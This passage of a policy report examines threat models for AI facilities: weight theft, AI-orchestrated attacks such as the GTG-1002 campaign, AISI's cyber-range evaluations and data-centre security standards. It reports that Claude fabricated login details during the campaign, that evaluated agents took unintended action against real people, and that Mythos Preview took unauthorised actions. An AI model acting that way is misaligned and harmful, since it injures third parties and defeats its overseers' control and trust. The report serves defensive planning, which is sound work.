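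Copying a model to make a cheaper product mainly harms the developer, but a copy that reproduces a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards also harms the public. A threat model built around catastrophic risk can reasonably treat these cases differently, as long as someone tests what the copies can do.

### What level have developers reached?

Most public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic claims to have met its ASL-3 standard since May 2025. Under its policy at the time, the chief executive and one other officer made that decision based on a report that was supposed to include independent checks of the threat model and tests by outside experts. ASL-3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers as SL3, except insiders who can access the weights. This comparison covers only what the two standards aim for, not how well Anthropic's defences would perform.

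RAND's experts generally understood in 2024 that many organisations already had many of the measures at the lower security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already be applying the basic measures for protecting insights. Both are estimates, and neither names a company. Anthropic recommends something like SL4 for the whole industry but declines to promise it alone, which suggests that it had not reached that level by July 2026. No organisation could reach SL5 when RAND wrote in 2024.

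Developers have a reason to say little about their security. Anthropic removed details from its public Roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but gave all full-time employees the complete version. Stating which category of attacker an outside team imitated in its latest test, and when the test took place, would reveal much less than listing controls.

A developer's claim to meet one of RAND's security levels would need care, because the levels are benchmarks and no body certifies compliance with them. A company could have most of the SL4 measures in place and its weights could still be easy to steal. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that a thief needs only one forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights.

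## How do AI systems themselves change the list of attackers?

RAND sorts attackers by the money, skill, staff and access behind them. These resources are a fair guide to what an attacker can do as long as skilled people are scarce, but AI agents make that guide less reliable. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools, so it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. A small group can rent one to do work that used to take a trained team. Separately, a developer's own agents can take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The IAEA's model threat statement has no row for such agents, since its insiders are people.

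### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that someone was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

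People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to intrusion and decided what data to take. Between those decisions, Claude searched for weaknesses, moved through networks and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The group mostly used freely available security-testing programs and put its own engineering into connecting them to the model.

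Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. But it also described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the campaign itself supports only the narrower conclusion that a strong attacker needed fewer people.

There are reasons to be careful with Anthropic's account. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is also hard to verify, because Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude. If the operators did other work elsewhere, the human share was higher. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that defenders could compare with their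 own records. The report also recommends using AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI. However, a company gains little from inventing a story in which spies misuse its product.

Anthropic responded by changing how it monitors its customers. It improved its detection of cyber misuse and started building early-warning systems for autonomous attacks.

### Ordinary attackers with rented agents

Better evidence about weaker attackers came in the autumn of 2026. Agentic offensive frameworks link a language model to hacking tools, so that the model can plan a step, examine the result and adapt. Security testers built these frameworks to probe networks legitimately, but attackers soon adopted them, often with cheap downloadable models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise'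 in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this increase since September. Recent targets of AI-assisted attacks include the Canadian government and the European Commission, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Some attributions of attacks to AI are tentative. Britain's prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but the government had not identified the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating his remark as a forensic finding.

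The agencies agree that the methods are old. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that a typical attacker could already get everything the tools offered. The American cyber agency, CISA, said that the frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the methods or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

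A weak attacker can become more dangerous by attacking more organisations. As a hypothetical example, if a simple attack works against one organisation in a hundred, a team that can try 20 a year will probably fail at all of them. If AI agents let the team try 1,000 a year, it should expect about ten successes.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled human attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only automated scanning. Agents, he says, can search any organisation's old websites and forgotten services. For an AI developer, the worry is that such a search could well find the kind of forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights that RAND warned of.

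AI affects some rows of the IAEA's model design basis threat (DBT) much more than others. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The entries on theft and sabotage can therefore stay, while those on expertise, software tools and persistence need review. The number of attackers becomes harder to fill in, because one person may run fifty copies of an agent. An authority could count only people and list the agents under tools, but the number would then be less useful to a planner.

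The IAEA's advice to define attackers by their characteristics, not their labels, remains sound when attackers can rent AI agents. A developer that places a group on RAND's scale by its label may rate it too low. The developer has to consider what the group can do with rented agents and move it up the scale if necessary.

### How AISI measures cyber ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked the models' cyber skills since 2023 using a suite of short, separate tasks and a set of simulated networks.

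Each task in the suite asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full suite has 96 tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work that usually requires ten years' experience. AISI records how long a human expert would need for each task, using timed experts for more than a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest.

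AISI then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models, meaning how long a task they can complete, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a software task AI can complete, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

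### What happens between two reviews

The IAEA's example interval for reviewing a threat assessment is 12 to 18 months. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows over an interval of *t* months by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

With *d* = 4.7, a 12-month interval contains about 2.6 doublings and an 18-month interval about 3.8. The table also includes the 36-month interval between Britain's routine revisions of its DBT.

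| Interval | Growth at 8 months per doubling (November 2025 estimate) | Growth at 4.7 months per doubling (February 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 3 times | about 6 times |
| 18 months | about 5 times | about 14 times |
| 36 months | about 23 times | about 200 times |

If the horizon is 16 minutes at one review, the later estimate would put it at about an hour and a half a year later and nearly four hours after 18 months. The 36-month figure mainly shows how absurd long extrapolations become. AISI calls its curve an imperfect model, not a prediction. It also found that leaving out any single AI model moved the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the horizon would grow 12 to 21 times over 18 months.

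The estimate already looks too slow. After February, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded the trend. AISI did not fit a new doubling time to them because it could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. The test suite had also become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and both models solved nearly all six. AISI kept raising its forecasts all year, but by December they had still lagged behind progress, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

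A longer time horizon does not mean a proportionally better chance of a successful attack. The suite's tasks come one at a time and nobody is defending the target, whereas a real intrusion needs many steps to succeed in a row. If an attack had ten independent steps and a model succeeded at each 80 per cent of the time, it would complete all ten in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰). The model may be able to retry a failed step, which raises the odds, but each retry gives defenders another chance to notice. The attacker also has to get into the network and then use what it steals, and the suite does not test either.

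Other features of the test make it understate what the models can do. One is the token limit, since AISI found that performance on longer exercises kept improving with token budgets well above it.

### Simulated networks

AISI tests whole attacks by building cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps. The best documented is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. The attack runs from scouting to control of the whole network, and a model's score is the number of steps it completes. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. AISI reported results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026).

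| Range | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network with a planted route | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026; a newer version finished 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network that includes operational technology | Mythos Preview failed in April; a newer version finished 3 of 10 |
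| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security and no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

AISI acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the two earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A model that would trigger many alarms therefore scores as well as one that would trigger few.

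AISI's Zero Energy range removed some of these advantages. AISI spent five months designing it, a security company helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its defences. It represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research, much like an AI developer. The models received a goal and no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The result supports OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its critical threshold for cyber ability.

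The test had substantial limitations. AISI turned off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one set of Windows protections. The range had automated protection but no security team. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. The exercise therefore shows what a model might do once an attacker is already partly inside the network. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting positions separately.

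Irregular, another evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators' findings are compatible if they mean different things by "hardened", and a network without human defenders is not fully hardened. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra's evasion at 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. For a planner protecting model weights, the evasion score may matter most, because a thief who cannot stay hidden has less time to copy such large files.

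Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, also declined to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. This advice serves as a public review trigger from a government agency, and it is unusual in naming a date.

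### The gap between closed and open models

Developers can monitor a closed model and ban customers who misuse it. They can do neither with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and users can often remove its safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An exercise on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither open model got as far as Claude.

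The lag between closed and open models is shorter than the IAEA's review interval. An ability that only a closed model has at one review may be available to almost anyone before the next, with no monitoring of its use. Haigh expected open models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027. AISI, which measured the lag, was more cautious and said its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps of spring 2026. A planner can allow for either case by recording which models have an ability that matters to the site and treating its arrival in an open model as a signpost.

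### The case for leaving the list alone

Defenders have access to the same tools. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002, and defenders have told AISI of significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. A company that fixes its flaws before attackers find them is safer than it was without AI. A developer of closed models can also use its newest model to defend its own network before any outsider has access to the model.

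Sceptics also say that events so far have not justified the alarm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good argument against predictions of immediate disaster but a weaker guide to planning, because safeguards limited the public version of GPT-5.5 and the frameworks that troubled the agencies in the autumn mostly used cheaper models.

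Since most intrusions exploit leaked passwords, poor configuration and unpatched software, the sensible response is largely to follow the old advice faster. Haigh acknowledged that none of his recommendations were new. In *Cyber chief* (2026), NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. On this view, the threat model was right but the sites had not put in place the defences it required, much as Y-12's fences and alarms were adequate on paper but not in practice.

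Elastic, a security company, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down a working system can take an hour. A plan that assumes staff have an hour to decide is no longer sound, even if every weakness it lists is familiar. The NCSC expects AI-based defence to be the best answer eventually, but says such programmes will take time to mature. Until then, attackers who can adopt a free tool overnight have an advantage over organisations that need a budget and a test period.

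### Agents inside the developer's own systems

In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It described the episode as one of several across the sector in which agents under evaluation did things their operators had not intended. Anthropic had earlier disclosed reckless and unauthorised actions by early versions of Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

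Their operators had given these agents access, so they were not outsiders, but they do not fit the idea of an insider either. People who screen employees look for debts, grievances and pressure from abroad, whereas the agents were pursuing goals assigned to them. Several standard measures against insiders therefore work differently on these agents.

| Measure | Against a human insider | Against a developer's own agent |
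|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Looks for motives and outside pressure | Testing takes its place, but behaviour in a test may differ from behaviour in use |
| Access log | Discourages people who fear identification | Useful only if someone reads it in time to intervene |
| Two-person rule | Relies on two people who judge separately | A second copy of the same model may share the first one's fault, so a person is a stronger check |
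| Limits on access | Each employee sees only what the job requires | The same, extended to tools and internet connections |

A planner could list such an agent in the threat statement as an active, non-violent insider, but a separate entry is clearer. The insider category would bring in most of the right controls but miss that a developer may run thousands of copies at once, all with the same weaknesses. An outsider might also use an agent with legitimate access for their own purposes, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. The separate entry would state what the agents can reach, what they may do without approval, and who can stop them and how quickly.

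AISI's agents were instructed to attack something and had the means to do it, unlike an agent that tidies up code, so these cases may not show how ordinary agents behave. However, developers run cyber evaluations on their most capable models, often with safeguards off, so the riskiest agents may be working close to the assets that most need protection.

AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations and committed to three changes, which *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) describes. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and the environments they run in. In assumption-based planning terms, its old arrangements assumed that agents would stay within their task, and the new controls are meant to work even if agents don't. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet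 access, so the set-up error in that range affected the result but didn't give the models a way to reach anyone outside.

AISI resumed most evaluations about two months after the public report, although it said that work remained. After 2001 the American nuclear agencies needed 20 months just to issue new threat statements. AISI had the advantage that it noticed the fault itself, owned the systems and could change them without building anything.

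## What attacks are AI data centres built to withstand?

The owners of an AI data centre cannot correct a mistake as quickly as AISI did, because they settle many of its defences when they choose the land, build the walls and order the chips. Several companies make these choices, and each may have a different attacker in mind.

### Who is responsible for the site

AI data centres are filled with specialised chips called accelerators. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computer systems into four zones, used for computing, storing data, connecting users and administering the other three. Around them are the plant rooms for power and cooling. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia estimate that one of the largest sites, Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, draws about 751 megawatts and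 runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors (Help Net Security). Sites of that size have known addresses and cannot be moved.

An AI data centre may have half a dozen parties responsible for its security, and no regulator gives them a common threat statement, whereas an American nuclear plant has a licensee that answers to the NRC for its security.

| Party | What it controls | What it has most reason to fear | What its threat model may leave out |
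|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, training code, its own staff | Theft or corruption of the model | Buildings, power and equipment it does not own |
| Cloud operator | Servers, networks, guards | Outages; one customer attacking another | A spy who wants one customer's model |
| Chip and equipment makers | Hardware designs and built-in software | Remote attacks on their products | Someone who can physically handle the chip |
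| Builder and subcontractors | Walls, cabling, drawings | Delay; theft of materials | Tampering that takes effect after handover |
| Power company | Grid connection, substations | Failures that affect many customers | The value of the work at one site |

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models for commercial accelerators, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force. The other entries are likely priorities rather than documented ones, and a particular company may plan more broadly.

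Some of these parties also have to guard against each other. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" at shared sites. Customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the site from malicious code a customer might run. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Lava Labs found that systems designed for trusted operators now serve unrelated customers.

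Two companies' security plans can each be sound and still miss the same threat. Suppose a developer assumes that the cloud operator screens its maintenance contractors. The operator does, but only for theft convictions, because it worries about stolen equipment. Neither company has planned for a technician with a clean record who works for a foreign intelligence service. At a nuclear plant, the design basis threat (DBT) would include such a technician, and the regulator would check the plant's security plan against it.

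*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists attacks that several vendors must defend against together among the most urgent problems. They also expect companies to spend too little on security, because a breach would harm competitors and national security as well as the company itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), another think tank, adds that a company that spends enough to stop state-backed hackers risks falling behind rivals that do not.

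### What an attacker might do there

Most public analyses begin with the theft of weights. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and moving them out in secret is difficult. An operator can exploit this by limiting how fast data can physically leave the area that holds the weights:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ capacity of the connection

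To use invented figures, an attacker would need about 116 days to copy a 10-terabyte model out through a connection that carries one megabyte per second. Even a highly skilled attacker could not do it faster without another way out, so staff would have nearly four months to notice. This estimate would go out of date if the developer later got the same abilities into a model a tenth of the size, which would take less than 12 days to copy.

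An attacker may prefer sabotage, by shutting the site down or quietly spoiling a training run. Guo and Tomlinson write that in the largest centres hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failure can halt a run of several weeks. Some defective chips also return wrong results without reporting an error. Staff could therefore easily mistake deliberate damage for an ordinary fault, and officials would then take longer to recognise that the threat had changed. The remedies for faults also help against sabotage, since a system that can restart from its last good state recovers from either.

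IAPS is concerned that attackers could alter cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs them. It considers parts made in China especially risky, though parts from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Guards and fences don't protect against a component that arrives already altered. Tampering with the software inside components is a particular worry because that software runs beneath the operating system and can survive when staff wipe a machine and reinstall everything. Attackers have already used the software supply chain, inserting a malicious package in December 2022 among the components that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, relied on.

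Insiders at a data centre include the developer's employees and the cloud operator's administrators and contractors. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, unlike the IAEA's model threat statement.

The site also depends on electricity from an outside supplier. The rules for the North American grid may not protect this supply much, because CIP-014 applies to substations whose loss could cause widespread failures. A substation that feeds only one data centre could fall outside the standard and still be essential to that data centre. The power company would still comply with the standard, and the data centre's owner would have no say in how well the company guards the substation.

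### The gap analysis of existing standards

New America, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that governments had mostly treated AI data centres as ordinary data centres, with no separate security requirements. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of a centre that trains frontier models and has one owner and one user. The standards include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its AI Risk Management Framework and its control catalogues SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, as well as the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls.

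Unlike a DBT, none of these standards starts from a stated attacker. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its own risks. SP 800-53 provides larger sets of controls for systems where a breach would cause more harm. SP 800-171 sets requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and a SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion on a company's own controls. A data centre can therefore meet any of them without anyone assessing whether it could stop a foreign intelligence service. The foundation's own threat model for training centres does include capable states and sophisticated insiders, and the foundation expects the threat to grow as models improve.

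The analysis found six gaps, each of which corresponds to an assumption that holds in an ordinary data centre.

| Subject | Usual assumption | What differs in a training centre |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Staff can inspect data as it enters and leaves | Most traffic passes between chips inside, in volumes that are hard to inspect |
| Management systems | A breach affects some machines | A breach can spread across the whole cluster |
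| Equipment | Buyers can demand security features | There are few suppliers, so buyers have little leverage |
| Checkpoints (saved states of a training run) | Back-ups help recovery | Each is also a portable copy of the model |
| Response | Staff can disconnect a suspect system | Stopping a run wastes expensive computing time |
| Leaking signals | Only classified sites need shielding | States may read signals that escape from equipment |

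The row on checkpoints shows how protecting against one attack can make another easier. Developers save checkpoints so that they lose hours of work instead of weeks after a fault or sabotage, but each checkpoint is another target for a thief. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres to provide redundancy, which would reduce the impact of losing any one of them. But extra sites can also help a thief, who can choose the one with the weakest defences if they all run the same model. Planners who use separate threat models for theft and sabotage will miss this conflict.

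The foundation recommends starting from an existing standard, SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems, and recording where an AI centre needs something different. In the meantime, it advises operators to treat checkpoint stores as highly sensitive, isolate the management network and prepare for incidents such as stolen weights or a poisoned training run. Starting from the old controls is sensible because they cover leaked passwords and unpatched software, which most intrusions still exploit. However, the analysis leaves out shared sites, and therefore the trust dilemma. It also leaves each operator to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for.

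### NIST's approach from supercomputers

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which asked for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft starts from high-performance computing (scientific supercomputers) because NIST already has a threat analysis and a tailored set of controls for it. It takes the four zones from that work, lists how an AI data centre differs, and derives threats from the differences.

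The largest change is in the zone where users connect. This zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's because an AI data centre may answer requests from many outsiders and fetch material from external databases. Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend logging queries and answers, partly to detect customers who are trying to distil the model. They also recommend continuously checking every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. A person should give final approval for actions with serious consequences, such as releasing a new model.

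Starting from supercomputers saves time because laboratories and companies have already worked on controls for them. It also means the analysis is organised by system component rather than by attacker. The analysis mentions industrial spies and state-sponsored groups but does not specify what level of attacker a site should be able to defeat. An operator could adopt every recommendation and still not know whether its defences would stop an ordinary criminal group or a top-priority state operation.

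The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the perimeter, the buildings, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to related work. They describe some threats in these areas, including hardware that arrives with a hidden way in, but not the defences against them. Dividing the work this way is reasonable for a standards agency, since different specialists know about chips and fences. The risk is that the writers of the separate documents will assume different attackers, as the separate companies do. The draft is at an early stage, and Guo and Tomlinson say they mean it as groundwork for later guidelines.

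### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, gives a much more alarming account. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, spent a year on the report. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals, and visited one data centre with a team of former special forces members. They concluded that all of today's leading AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, according to Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

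Gladstone's most specific claims are the hardest to check. It says it learned of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a large American company's AI data centre, and of another that targeted a component whose loss would have closed a site for months. It names neither company. It also claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, but the public version omits the details. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone of two weaknesses through which a state could steal model weights. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Gladstone also has a commercial interest in the subject, and a visit to one site is weak evidence for a claim about all sites.

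Some of the argument does not depend on the secret parts. Many important components come mostly or entirely from China, and some have waiting lists of several years, so losing one would be serious whether an attacker or a fire destroyed it. The cost comparison would also survive a large error, since an attack 100 times as expensive as claimed would still cost only a thousandth of the value of the site. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, likewise judged that new AI data centres were not on track to resist advanced states. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs. These experts work in the same small field and may have heard some of the same stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence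 than agreement among independent witnesses.

Even an operator who doubts the report can use it to find weaknesses. They can list the parts the site cannot run without and ask each supplier how long a replacement would take. If an unguarded part with no backup would take 18 months to replace, the operator has found a weakness without knowing how anyone would attack it.

### Designing against the strongest states

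Unlike NIST's draft, Thiergart and colleagues specify an attacker. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state's infrastructure. Their task force was founded in March 2025 and includes security staff from AI developers, former officials and data-centre companies. It does not expect every developer to build SL5 sites now, but it wants them to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

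In one design, the network used to develop and run the most sensitive models has no connection to any outside network. The model weights are kept in even more isolated enclaves, each within a single building, which run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must be moved on encrypted storage devices. The rooms follow American rules for handling top intelligence material, with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, normally no windows, and shielding against signal leaks. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

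The SL5 draft conflicts with the direction of the industry. Guo and Tomlinson describe how companies join data centres in different places to train a single model, because one site cannot supply enough power or cooling. Under the draft, such training may be infeasible unless researchers find a way to do it with occasional deliveries of storage devices. The task force lists whether this can be done as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also says nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned.

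RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) focuses on inference, which means running a model that is already trained. Its design divides the site into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Each part has as few functions as possible, so there is less for an attacker to exploit. Engineers use formal methods on the most critical components, proving mathematically that each one behaves as specified. Because questions still have to reach the model and answers have to leave, much of the security depends on the rules for passing data between the parts, and engineers would formally verify those rules too.

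Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young made similar choices about four months earlier in a presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). Their method begins with the losses the owner cannot accept and then removes every step and feature the site does not need. They see limited potential in the alternative, adding controls to a general-purpose system. Their method should make a design less sensitive to errors about the attacker, because no attacker, weak or strong, can use a connection that does not exist. It still rests on assumptions about the defence, for instance that the builders installed the diodes correctly and that nobody has altered the few parts that remain.

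In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. It now says that developers can build these centres with proven technology. The two statements are compatible because the new one covers a much smaller task than protecting a whole company that trains models and employs hundreds of researchers. The new statement is also about a design, and RAND recommends that developers begin detailed design and prototyping. Only attacks by skilled testers on a working site would show how well the parts work together.

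Such centres would be less useful to their users. RAND names limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints. A model there could not browse the web or operate a customer's systems, which is much of what people now want from AI agents. Fixed software gives an attacker fewer chances to insert malicious code, but it also makes flaws slower to correct. RAND therefore recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young accepted an intermittent service for work that can tolerate delay. If RAND's centres do the same, emergency services would need a second system for urgent requests.

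IAPS deals with the far larger number of sites that will never be built this way. It proposes a security standard for AI data centres that starts with current best practice and rises in phases to protection against states. IAPS points out that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems, so meeting the standard would not guarantee protection. It also wants governments to fund neglected research, but researchers struggle to study signals that leak from AI chips because the designs are secret. Governments would also arrange for companies to report breaches and near misses, which companies may not want to do. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. Finally, IAPS wants governments to help move important supply chains out of China, but new factories take years to build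 and the data centres are going up now.

### Buildings, chips and assumptions

A building can last for decades, while its owner may replace the chips every few years. Assumptions about attackers can change in months, as AISI's measurements of cyber ability have shown. If a company finalises a site's design in 2026 and opens the site in 2028, the threat model behind the design will already be two years old.

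The IAEA advises designing new nuclear sites to withstand a more demanding threat than today's. Doing this for every part of a data centre would be very expensive, and much of the money would go to protection that staff could add later. It makes most sense for the parts that are hard to change. Under Dewar's timing rule, the owner should settle a part at the start if it would take longer to build than the warning is likely to last.

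| Feature | Can the owner change it later? | What to do at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Location and surrounding land | Only by moving | Leave room for outer fences and controlled areas |
| Shielded, continuous walls and ceilings | Only with major building work | Build at least one hall to the stricter standard |
| Security features in chips | Not in chips already made | Tell suppliers what the next generation needs |
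| Network layout | Yes, with long interruptions | Keep the weights in one area with one narrow exit |
| Vetted staff | Yes, but slowly | Begin vetting before the need is urgent |
| Software, access rights, limits on outgoing data | Yes, quickly | Record the assumption behind each setting |

Thiergart and colleagues explain that engineers have to design security features into a chip before its plans go to the factory, and that these features take years to develop. An owner who expects to buy new chips in 2032 may therefore need to ask for stronger protection by about 2029. Each purchase is also a regular chance to update part of the site. A company could require a full review of its threat model before every large order, while it can still act on the result.

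Experts disagree about how much security owners can add to a finished building. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary level of security. IAPS takes the milder view that building security in early is simpler and cheaper, but only sometimes essential. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the price of components would not prevent owners from later adding defences against leaking signals, such as enclosures. Somebody would have to keep inspecting those defences for tampering.

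Existing sites are also less likely to be stranded because owners already rebuild them for new chips. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and the Maryland and Sandia researchers note that older data centres cannot run such equipment without rebuilding. Owners can add shielding during the rebuild for much less than it would cost as a separate project, but they cannot change the site's location or retrofit chips already in the racks this way.

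If a data centre cannot reach the necessary security level, the developer can delete the copy of a sensitive model there and run a less dangerous one instead. The Department of Energy lacked this option at Hanford, where it had to pay to guard plutonium that it could not ship. Deleting the copy leaves less computing capacity for the developer's best model, so the developer will be reluctant to do it when demand is high. It also has to make sure that no checkpoint or back-up remains at the site.

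## Who could set and update a common threat model for AI facilities?

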